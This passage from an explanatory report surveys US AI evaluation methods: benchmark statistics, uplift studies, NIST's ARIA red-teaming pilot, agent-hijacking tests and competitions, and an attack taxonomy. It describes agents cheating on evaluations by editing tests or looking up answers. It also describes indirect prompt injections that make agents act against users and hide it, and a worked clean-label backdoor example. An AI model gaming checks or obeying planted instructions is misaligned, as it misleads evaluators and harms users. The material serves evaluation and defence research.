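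Cheating in this sense means getting credit in a way the test's designers did not intend, and it doesn't require an intent to deceive. For example, an agent asked to repair a program could look up the published repair online or change the program's tests so that the broken version passes. A grader that checks only the final state of the program would count both as successes.

Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts as well as count passes, and they need a rule for what to do when they find a problem. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but its transcripts show that it cheated on six of the 60. Counting those six as failures gives a score of 54%. Excluding them gives 54 out of 94, or about 57%. Fixing the loophole and rerunning the six tasks would give the best evidence, though it takes more work and the agent may find another loophole.

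How evaluators score cheating matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. An agent that looked up an answer might have been able to find it unaided, so scoring the attempt as a failure could make the model seem safer than it is. Counting the attempt as a success could make it seem more dangerous. If a report gives the number of affected tasks and the rule used to score them, readers can recalculate the result.

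AI tools make it possible to search thousands of transcripts for cheating, but they can miss it or flag it where there is none, so people still need to check a sample. Repeating the test makes the score more precise, but it doesn't correct the error from a loophole that an agent can exploit in every run.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Evaluation results are uncertain even when the agent doesn't cheat and the grader makes no mistakes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the margin of error differs.

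A made-up example shows why. A benchmark has 100 questions, and the evaluator runs each one five times. The model always solves 60 of the questions, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the remaining 20. Its accuracy is

(60 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 0.70, or 70%.

The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the exercise. To calculate it, let n be the number of questions, K the number of runs per question and pᵢ the model's chance of solving question i. Two kinds of variation matter:

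- W, the variation within questions, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Only the 20 half-solved questions contribute, so W = 20 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.05.
- B, the variation between questions, is the average squared distance of pᵢ from 0.70. Here B = (60 × 0.30² + 20 × 0.20² + 20 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.16.

If the evaluator cares only about these 100 questions, a repeat of the exercise would use the same questions. Only the model's inconsistency can change the score:

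standard error of benchmark accuracy = √(W / (K × n)) = √(0.05 / 500) = 0.01, or 1 point.

If the evaluator cares about all similar questions, a repeat would use 100 new ones. They might happen to be easier or harder, so B comes in as well:

standard error of generalized accuracy = √((B + W/K) / n) = √((0.16 + 0.01) / 100) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The evaluator can therefore report 68% to 72% for this benchmark, but a wider range of about 62% to 78% for questions of this kind.

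The formulas can also help an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more runs or more questions. With 50 runs per question instead of five, the standard error for the benchmark would fall to about 0.3 points, but the standard error for the wider population of questions would stay at 4. Using 400 questions instead of 100 would halve that second error to about 2 points. An evaluator therefore has to add questions to learn much about the wider population.

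In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the true chances from the runs. One run per question isn't enough to estimate W, because a single correct answer looks the same whether the model always solves the question or got lucky.

NIST's *New Report* describes a common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the questions' scores by √n, which gives the 4-point figure in the example. NIST finds that this method is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Another shortcut, treating all 500 answers as independent, gives about 2 points and is wrong for both. An evaluator learns less about other questions from five attempts at one question than from one attempt at each of five questions.

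The difference can affect whether an evaluator concludes that one model is better than another. Suppose another model scores 74% with similar standard errors. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points on this benchmark and about 5.8 points for the wider population of questions. The other model is clearly better at these 100 questions, but the evidence that it is better at such questions in general is weak. Comparing the models question by question could reduce the larger standard error, since both answered the same easy and hard questions.

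### What mixed models add

NIST's main technical proposal is to analyse benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which researchers in other fields use routinely and AI evaluators seldom do. A GLMM estimates the abilities of the AI models and the difficulty of the questions together. A simple version for answers that are either right or wrong is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that a certain AI model solves a certain question, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side, called the log odds, converts a probability into a number that can take any value. A model with an ability of 1 has about a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0, and about a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. The word "mixed" means that the statistician treats some quantities as fixed, such as a model's ability, and others as random draws from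 a larger population, such as the difficulty of each question.

This extra structure lets evaluators learn more from the same answers. NIST applied the GLMM to results from 22 advanced language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's accuracy estimates were close to the plain averages, with narrower confidence intervals for generalized accuracy.

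The difficulty estimates can also reveal faults in a benchmark. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions were hard for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for language models, or perhaps the labels are unreliable for people too. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't use those labels to pick "expert-level" questions for a model.

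A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, a distinction that average scores don't show. The models NIST examined averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models did much better on some questions than others but were fairly consistent across attempts at each one. On the logic problems, scores differed less between questions, and the models were less consistent on each one.

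The narrower intervals depend on assumptions about the data, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulty. NIST says that a GLMM provides some ways to check its assumptions, and that the gain in precision holds when the model fits. Generalized accuracy also assumes that a benchmark's questions represent a larger population, which is harder to test with any formula. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random, and if they kept only questions that earlier AI systems got wrong, it's unclear what wider population the result describes.

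### Criticism of the benchmark draft

Public comments on draft AI 800-2 mostly accepted the aim of making benchmarks more rigorous and asked NIST to measure more things. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

The earlier example supports them. Compare the model that always solves 60 questions, solves 20 half the time and never solves 20 with another that has a 70% chance of solving every question. Both have an accuracy of 70%. Their behaviour over five attempts at each question is very different:

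| Expected share of questions | 60 always, 20 half the time, 20 never | 70% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on all five attempts | 61% | 17% |
| Solved at least once | 79% | Almost 100% |

A company that wants to automate its invoices would prefer the more consistent model and could avoid using it for the tasks it always fails. A hacker who can retry an attack and needs only one success would prefer the less consistent one. A report that gives only average accuracy cannot help either of them choose, or help a safety tester see which model is more dangerous.

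AI 800-3, which NIST published before the Princeton comment, already partly addresses the concern because its methods separate consistent models from inconsistent ones. Adding a measure of consistency to every benchmark report would be a modest change, since evaluators who run each question several times already have the data.

Civil rights groups wanted NIST to broaden its draft guidance. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and 17 other groups signed a letter led by the National Fair Housing Alliance that asked NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements of the framework and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, including housing and lending. The alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) also praised NIST for trying to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

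The request for specialised benchmarks fits the draft's advice to choose a test that matches the objective. An overall score can also hide poor service to a small group. If a housing chatbot answers 92% of 900 English questions correctly and 72% of 100 Spanish ones, its overall accuracy is still 90%. Requiring evaluators to follow civil rights principles would be harder, because NIST's guideline is voluntary. But NIST could recommend that they report results for each affected group, which would give regulators and courts better evidence for enforcing the laws that do apply.

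It is hard to tell how much influence the comments have had, because NIST said it did not plan to publish them and its list of updates shows no revised draft. By contrast, NIST issued a second draft of the misuse guidelines within six months and explained the main changes.

### Uplift studies

A benchmark tests a model on its own, but marginal risk depends on what people can do with it. A novice may not understand a model's correct answer, and an expert may get excellent work from a model with a mediocre score. Uplift studies directly measure how people perform when using a model. They are also useful for tasks that aren't dangerous. For example, an employer may want to know whether AI speeds up its programmers. CAISI's draft NIST SP 2400-801 is the agency's first guideline devoted to uplift studies.

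In the simplest design, chance decides who works with the AI system and who works without it:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for example in skill or motivation. It spreads such differences across both groups, and the standard error shows how much imbalance could remain by chance.

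With people as the subjects, that error is often large. Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a laboratory planning task with AI and 30% succeed, while 20% of another 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27 points, so the study is consistent with both no uplift and more than a doubling of the success rate. A developer who announced "no significant uplift" would be statistically correct but could badly mislead the public. Cutting the standard error to 3 points would take about 410 people in each group, and in a biology study each participant might need days of supervised work.

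Experiments with software developers show how the design can fail even when researchers can recruit enough people. In a trial with data from February to June 2025, the testing organisation METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20%. It began a larger trial with newer tools in August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI.

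This refusal probably made the estimate too low. The developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so those who remain tend to gain less. Randomising the remaining volunteers doesn't correct for this. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time they had spent on each task.

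Other researchers have run into difficulties with such trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to list the methodological problems of uplift studies and possible solutions. RCTs are randomised controlled trials, which medical researchers use to test drugs. Unlike a drug, an AI system may change before a long study ends. It is also harder to keep from the control group, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot.

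METR has since tried a design that needs no group without AI. Its research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on making the same model-training script run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each participant to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

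This design makes it easier to recruit people who won't give up AI, and it fits the idea of marginal risk in AI 800-1, because the relevant baseline before a new model's release is often the best model people can already use. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and over a series of such comparisons the baseline shifts, as it does with marginal risk. A study whose control group used no AI would measure the accumulated effect, if enough people were willing to join.

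The pilot also used only one task. More participants would reduce the uncertainty about how much Fable 5 helps with that script, but METR would need more tasks to find out whether it helps as much with other research. Similarly, the evaluator with 100 benchmark questions needed new questions more than extra runs.

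## NIST's red-teaming trials: the ARIA pilot and attacks on AI agents

NIST's draft on misuse risk advises developers to give a red team a clear goal and a measure of success, but lets them choose both. Two teams could therefore attack the same model and produce results that can't be compared. Since 2024 NIST has tried to make red-teaming more like measurement. In a pilot called ARIA, it defined failure in advance, had people attack AI applications and converted their conversations with the applications into scores. Its AI center measured how often planted text could make AI agents act against their users' interests, first with a small team of staff and later with data from a public competition. These are research projects, and nobody has to use their methods or pass their tests.

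### How ARIA works

NIST announced its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in June 2024 and began the pilot, ARIA 0.1, that October, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. The programme starts from the observation that an AI system can do its job well and still cause harm, as Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explained in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. For example, a benchmark can show that a chatbot sometimes gives false answers, but not whether ordinary users come across those answers, notice that they are false or act on them.

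ARIA therefore tests each application at three levels:

| Level | Who talks to the application | What NIST wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | An engineer running scripted prompts | Whether the application does what its developer claims |
| Red-teaming | People trying to make it fail | Whether they can, and under what conditions |
| Field testing | People using it normally | Whether they meet harmful or helpful information, notice it and intend to act on it |

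Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. All seven were chatbots built for one or more of three scenarios. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explained what each scenario stands for:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private data, trade secrets and dangerous information.
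- **Meal Planner.** The application suggests food that suits the user's diet, allergies and tastes. Unsuitable recipes stand in for the risk that an AI system serves some groups of people worse than others.
- **Pathfinder.** The application plans trips. Invented landmarks and impossible routes stand in for the false statements that chatbots make with confidence.

The stand-ins let NIST study how people extract protected information without exposing anyone's real data. But to draw conclusions about privacy from the TV scenario, an evaluator would need evidence that applications that leak spoilers also tend to leak personal records. Plot summaries are widely available online and probably in the model's training data, while a company's chatbot usually gets customer records from a database, so a safeguard that works for one might fail for the other.

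NIST listed permitted and prohibited outcomes for each scenario. An application could break the rules by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. A red-teaming exercise that counted only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused to answer anything.

NIST then gave each group written instructions. For the travel application, it asked red teamers to elicit a false route, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu, and asked field testers to plan a trip they might really take. Afterwards, red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. Field testers rated the application and said whether they would watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip.

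### From conversations to scores

Trained annotators read the conversations from all three levels. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation* slides, they first judged whether the application had broken a guardrail, then assessed other qualities, such as whether the answers were useful, relevant and up to date. NIST (2025) reported seven annotators, 508 annotated conversations and 1,582 sets of judgments for the pilot.

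Even with written rules, the annotators often found it hard to tell whether an application had failed. In 741 judgments on the guardrail question, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). NIST also reported a smaller set of 267 "calibrated" judgments, with 49 violations. Among definite answers, the violation rate was 29% in the first set and 18% in the calibrated set. Calibration usually means that annotators compare their judgments and agree on how to apply the rules. If that explains the difference, it lowered the violation rate by more than a third, but the two sets may also have covered different conversations.

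NIST combined the judgments and questionnaires into a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, described its structure as a "measurement tree". Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. At each step up the tree, a simple rule combines several numbers into one:

1. Answers to the same question produce a score for that question.
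2. The scores for the questions produce one figure for the annotators and another for the testers.
3. The average of those two figures is the score for the testing level. Model testing has no tester questionnaire, so the annotators' figure stands alone.
4. The worst of the three levels becomes the overall score.

In the travel application's red-teaming sessions, for example, the annotators' figure was 3.52 and the testers' was 2.24, for an average of 2.88. This was higher than the application's scores in model testing (0.72) and field testing (2.36), so its overall risk score was also 2.88.

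A reader can trace a high score down the tree to the questions that caused it. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quoted Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, as saying that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

### What the pilot found

NIST published example scores for three applications. The scores measure "validity and reliability", roughly whether each application did what it was supposed to and did so consistently.

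| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each performed a different task. Comparisons within a row make more sense, and they show that the same application scored differently across levels. The meal planner did worst on scripted prompts, which weren't designed to break it, and best with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggested that the users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the application may have struggled with scripted prompts, or that the prompts may have been unlike real requests. They also noted that the high scores came from small samples.

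Attacks made the applications break their rules more. On the guardrail question alone, all three had higher risk scores in red-teaming than in field testing: 3.87 compared with 3.42 for travel, 5.40 with 3.26 for TV, and 4.24 with 2.50 for meals. The TV results also suggest that people don't always notice a failure. Field testers' answers about spoilers gave a risk score of 0, the lowest possible, but annotators who read the same conversations scored guardrail violations at 3.26.

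The red-teaming score is much less sensitive to successful attacks than its name suggests. For the travel application, the annotators' figure combined eight questions. Only one was about guardrails, while others asked whether the conversation was natural and whether the answers contained superfluous information. If the guardrail score had been 10 instead of 3.87, with every other answer unchanged, the red-teaming score would have risen only from 2.88 to about 3.26. That may be acceptable in a general measure of reliability, but a buyer checking whether an application resists attack should look at the guardrail question separately. NIST says it will explore giving some questions more weight.

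The results also depend on how scores are combined. NIST used the median of the field testers' question scores, which was 5.00 for the TV application, while the mean was about 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the application's field-testing score to about 3.46 and its overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. Its weak point would then have appeared to be red-teaming rather than ordinary use.

The pilot was also small. Greenberg and colleagues drew on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and annotations of 196 sessions, whereas the evaluation plan had envisaged hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers once the programme was fully running. The scores have no margins of error, which is one reason Greenberg and colleagues did not rank the models. Another limit is that NIST decided which questions counted towards validity and reliability only after the testing was over. It plans to decide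 this when designing future evaluations, which would prevent evaluators from choosing questions after seeing the results.

NIST does not use ARIA for certification or oversight and sets no passing score. The programme has continued since the pilot report came out in November 2025. A group in the NIST AI Consortium is working on annotation tools for it. NIST's website also lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, on how to set up this kind of evaluation.

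### Turning an agent against its user

The ARIA applications only produced text. An AI agent can also send emails, run programs and move money, so an attacker who gains control of it can do more damage. Agent hijacking is one form of what NIST's taxonomy of attacks calls indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and never has to interact with the agent directly. This works because agents built on language models generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data in one stream of text, and can mistake the data for instructions.

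The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published tests of this attack on 17 January 2025 in a blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich, with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across planted text that directs it to a different, harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

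The agent ran on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks aimed at this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

The team developed its attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others it had held back. Otherwise, the 81% might have reflected attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments. The model is now obsolete, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of attacks. The 11% measured the agent's resistance to attacks that were already public when its developer was working on it, and was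 a poor guide to how well it would resist an attacker prepared to spend time on new ones.

The institute also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious harmful tasks, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. It recommended reporting results for each task as well as an average. An agent that is easily tricked into sending a harmless email but rarely into running a malicious program poses a smaller risk than one with the opposite pattern, even if both have the same average.

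### Why the number of tries matters

Most tests of this kind try each attack once, but an attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send 25. If p is the chance that a single try succeeds, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries (1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72). At 0.5% per try, the chance is about 12% after 25 tries and passes 50% after 139.

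The US AI Safety Institute's attacks had an average success rate of 57% across five harmful tasks. When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If the tries had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, it would have risen to almost exactly 100%.

The formula fails here because the chance of success varies between situations. Suppose each try has a 71% chance of success in four-fifths of the situations and never works in the rest. The average success rate is then 57% after one try and 80% after 25, because by then the attack has almost certainly succeeded wherever it can. The institute's data may have had a different pattern, but this one reproduces both of its figures.

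The gap can be much larger for a rarer attack. An average success rate of 5% could mean a 5% chance in every situation, which gives a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 tries. It could also mean a 50% chance in a tenth of the situations and none in the others, which gives only about 10% on average. A tester who makes one try in each situation can't distinguish these cases, just as an evaluator who runs each benchmark question once can't tell whether a model is consistent.

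Real attackers also change their approach after a failure, which makes later tries more likely to work than the formula implies. But the user or the company running the agent may notice the failed attempts and block the sender. A useful report would therefore state the number of tries, the success rate after one try and after all of them, and whether the attackers could see the results and adapt.

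### The public competition

Staff from two government institutes found the attacks behind the 81% figure, but a competition brings in many more people. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run several with government support. The largest, the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and paid $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models, more than 60,000 of them successful. The US AI Safety Institute joined as a co-judge shortly before the challenge ended.

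A later competition focused on agent hijacking. Gray Swan hosted it, and UK AISI and several AI companies sponsored it. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and receives data from the competition to improve its own tests. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post on CAISI's research blog, describes the competition, and a March 2026 paper gives the full results.

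*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't concentrate on a developer they disliked.

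A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final message revealed the attack. Most users read only that message, so a hidden attack is likely to do more harm than an obvious one.

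Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of their attempts, and broke every model at least once. But the models differed a great deal, and the size of the difference depends on the measure:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Success rate when the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

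Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by attempts, and about three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios. A company comparing the two agents would probably care more about the first measure if it expected casual attackers, and more about the second if it expected a determined attacker with time to keep trying.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between the models' scores on a science benchmark and their vulnerability was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the others, but none of the rerun attacks that had beaten Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testers who work only on vulnerable models may therefore learn little about more resistant ones.

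The organisers gave the attackers advantages they would seldom have in real life. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the separate filters that normally screen an agent's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. That seems right about the attackers' information but not their skill, since many attempts came from people with little experience. An expert using only the best attacks could do better than the average for all participants, as the reruns against Gemini show.

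### What remains unstandardised

These trials used different testers, and it's hard to separate a model's weakness from the testers' ability. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The success rates might have been lower without them, and organisers have no agreed test of red teamers' skill that would let them correct for differences in ability. A report can at least describe the testers' experience and show how much the result depends on the best of them.

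Effort is easier to record, but evaluators have not settled on a unit. ARIA asked red teamers to count their own attacks and rate the effort from 1 to 5, but people can misremember or define an "attack" differently. The competition's software logged every attempt. The organisers could still count either attempts or submissions, because participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Participants made 67,634 submissions. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a reader who didn't know which count the organisers had used could be wrong by a factor of four.

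The rule for when to stop can distort a result even more. Suppose each attack on an agent has a 5% chance of success, and many teams test the agent, each stopping at its first success. A team that succeeds on its second try reports 50%, and one that needs 40 tries reports 2.5%. On average, the teams would report about 16%, more than three times the true rate. Stopping after a run of failures can make the rate look too low. A team that fails 60 times in a row may conclude that the agent is safe, but at a true rate of 5%, about one team in 22 would see such a run by chance. Setting the number of tries in advance avoids the overestimate, and reporting a margin of error helps with the underestimate.

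Testers also need to know when to stop for safety reasons, for example if an agent starts affecting systems outside the test. The blog post *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* proposes rules that set these stopping conditions beforehand, along with the exact system under test, the methods testers may use and the evidence they must keep.

Two exercises are comparable only if enough of these conditions match. The models and scenarios changed between the 2025 challenge and the later competition, and the later attackers also had to conceal what they had done, so the similar success rates (about 3.4% and 3.2%) don't mean that agents' security stayed the same. Conditions also varied within the later competition, where the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning, or "thinking", for ten of the 13 models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In reruns,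 Kimi K2 was somewhat more resistant to attacks with thinking on.

MeriTalk reported that CAISI has asked companies how they measure and improve the security of agents, which suggests that the center does not consider the methods settled. The planned ISO/IEC specification on red-teaming could standardize some of the terms. Government institutes in several countries have also tried common methods in joint tests of agents.

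### The case for and against competitions

Unlike fixed benchmarks, competitions keep producing new attacks. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk from Gray Swan, warned that good results on existing benchmarks can give developers "a false sense of security", and the jump from 11% to 81% in the government tests supports that. Competitions are also cheap. The $40,000 in prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the models and staff time. CAISI also values the data because it shows how dedicated attackers work and how their methods transfer between models.

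The main objection is that competitions are a poor method of measurement. Participants choose which models and scenarios to attack, learn as they go and copy what works, so nobody can repeat the exercise under the same conditions. The prizes also encourage them to look for attacks that satisfy the judges rather than ones a criminal would find profitable. And the organisers judged each attack only once per model, although their own reruns showed that a successful attack often failed when repeated on the same model.

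Dziemian and colleagues answer part of this objection. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.5% and 8.5%, though it might explain smaller gaps.

There is also a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its model did best. Google's model did worst, and none of the paper's authors are from Google. The hidden model names and automatic checks make favouritism by participants unlikely, but the choice of scenarios may still have suited some developers better than others. An organiser without commercial ties to the companies could choose the scenarios, but would lose some of the companies' expertise.

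A list of working attacks is useful to criminals, so the organisers released their testing software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. They gave the full data to the British and American institutes, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. Most outside researchers therefore have to ask the organisers to run the full test for them. A company can also train its next model against the attacks it received, so a good score on the same 2,679 attacks might reflect that training.

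## US cybersecurity guidelines for AI systems

In most organisations, the security team that protects AI systems against attacks found by red-teaming already follows rules written for ordinary computer systems. NIST wants these teams to extend those rules to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons: an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on, and many organisations already have procedures for applying NIST's security controls and checking that they work.

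Ordinary cybersecurity rules leave gaps for AI systems because an attacker can change a model's behaviour without breaking into anything, for example by influencing the data it learns from. NIST has therefore written a vocabulary for attacks on AI and is adapting three of its general cybersecurity documents to cover AI. All of these are voluntary guidelines.

| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
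|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Names and classifies attacks on AI | Final, March 2025; a draft successor, SP 2400-102, is open for comment until 18 December 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* | Helps developers build models securely | Final, July 2024 |
| Control overlays for NIST SP 800-53 | Adapt individual security controls to particular uses of AI | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
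| NIST IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Helps an organisation set its priorities for AI and cybersecurity | Preliminary draft, 16 December 2025; comments closed 30 January 2026 |

### A common vocabulary for attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. Specialists in AI and in cybersecurity often use different terms when they discuss these attacks. For example, cybersecurity specialists call the protection of secrets "confidentiality", while AI researchers tend to discuss leaks under "privacy", even when the leaked secret is a model's design. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of terms. Its authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and UK AISI, among others.

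NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* first separates predictive AI, which makes forecasts or sorts things into categories, from generative AI. It then classifies an attack by its stage and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

Suppose a company screens job applications with a predictive model that it regularly retrains on its hiring records. A dishonest recruitment agency could manipulate the model through data poisoning. The agency first sends the company several excellent candidates, all with the same unusual phrase in their CVs. The company hires most of them, and the retrained model learns to associate the phrase with good employees. The agency then puts the phrase in the CVs of weak candidates.

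| Question | Answer for this attack |
|---|---|
| At what stage does it happen? | In training, when the phrase enters the data, and again in deployment, when the agency uses it |
| What is the goal? | An integrity violation: the model gives the wrong answers that the attacker wants |
| What can the attacker control? | Some of the training data and some later inputs, but not the labels (the records of who was hired) |
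| What does the attacker know? | Very little about the model, which makes this a "black-box" attack |

Vassilev and colleagues call this a clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021). The labels are "clean" because the hiring records are accurate, and the phrase is a backdoor because the model's answers change only when the phrase appears.

Changing any of the answers can change the defence. An employee who could edit the hiring records wouldn't need excellent candidates, and the company could respond by restricting who can edit the records. That restriction wouldn't stop the agency, because it sends its CVs through the normal channel.

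The same kind of access can also serve other goals. In an availability attack, the attacker fills the training data with nonsense until the model is useless to everyone, which is the AI equivalent of crashing a website. A privacy attack may not need access to the training data. For example, an attacker may be able to work out whether a certain person's CV was in it by sending the finished model carefully chosen questions.

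For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around a developer's restrictions on a model. Misuse connects the two senses of AI security, since the attacker defeats one of the system's protections to use the system as a weapon. One technique can serve several goals. For example, the index lists direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

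What a company can learn from a security test depends on how much the attacker knows about the system. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know that much, but testers assume it to find out how a system would hold up in the worst case. A company that tests only "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker has little or no such knowledge, may not learn much about the danger from a former employee who knows the system well.

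The taxonomy is less useful for stopping attacks. Cryptographers can prove that some codes are secure under certain conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for widely used machine learning algorithms. Some researchers have proved limits on how well common defences can work. Developers therefore tend to adopt defences that seem to work in practice, but new attacks may defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues describe the weaknesses of common defences and leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

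They also gave agents less than a page of their own, although they covered indirect prompt injection, the usual way to hijack an agent, at more length. The draft successor, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, again has a contributor from UK AISI, so the British and American institutes are developing terms as well as tests together.

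### Secure development

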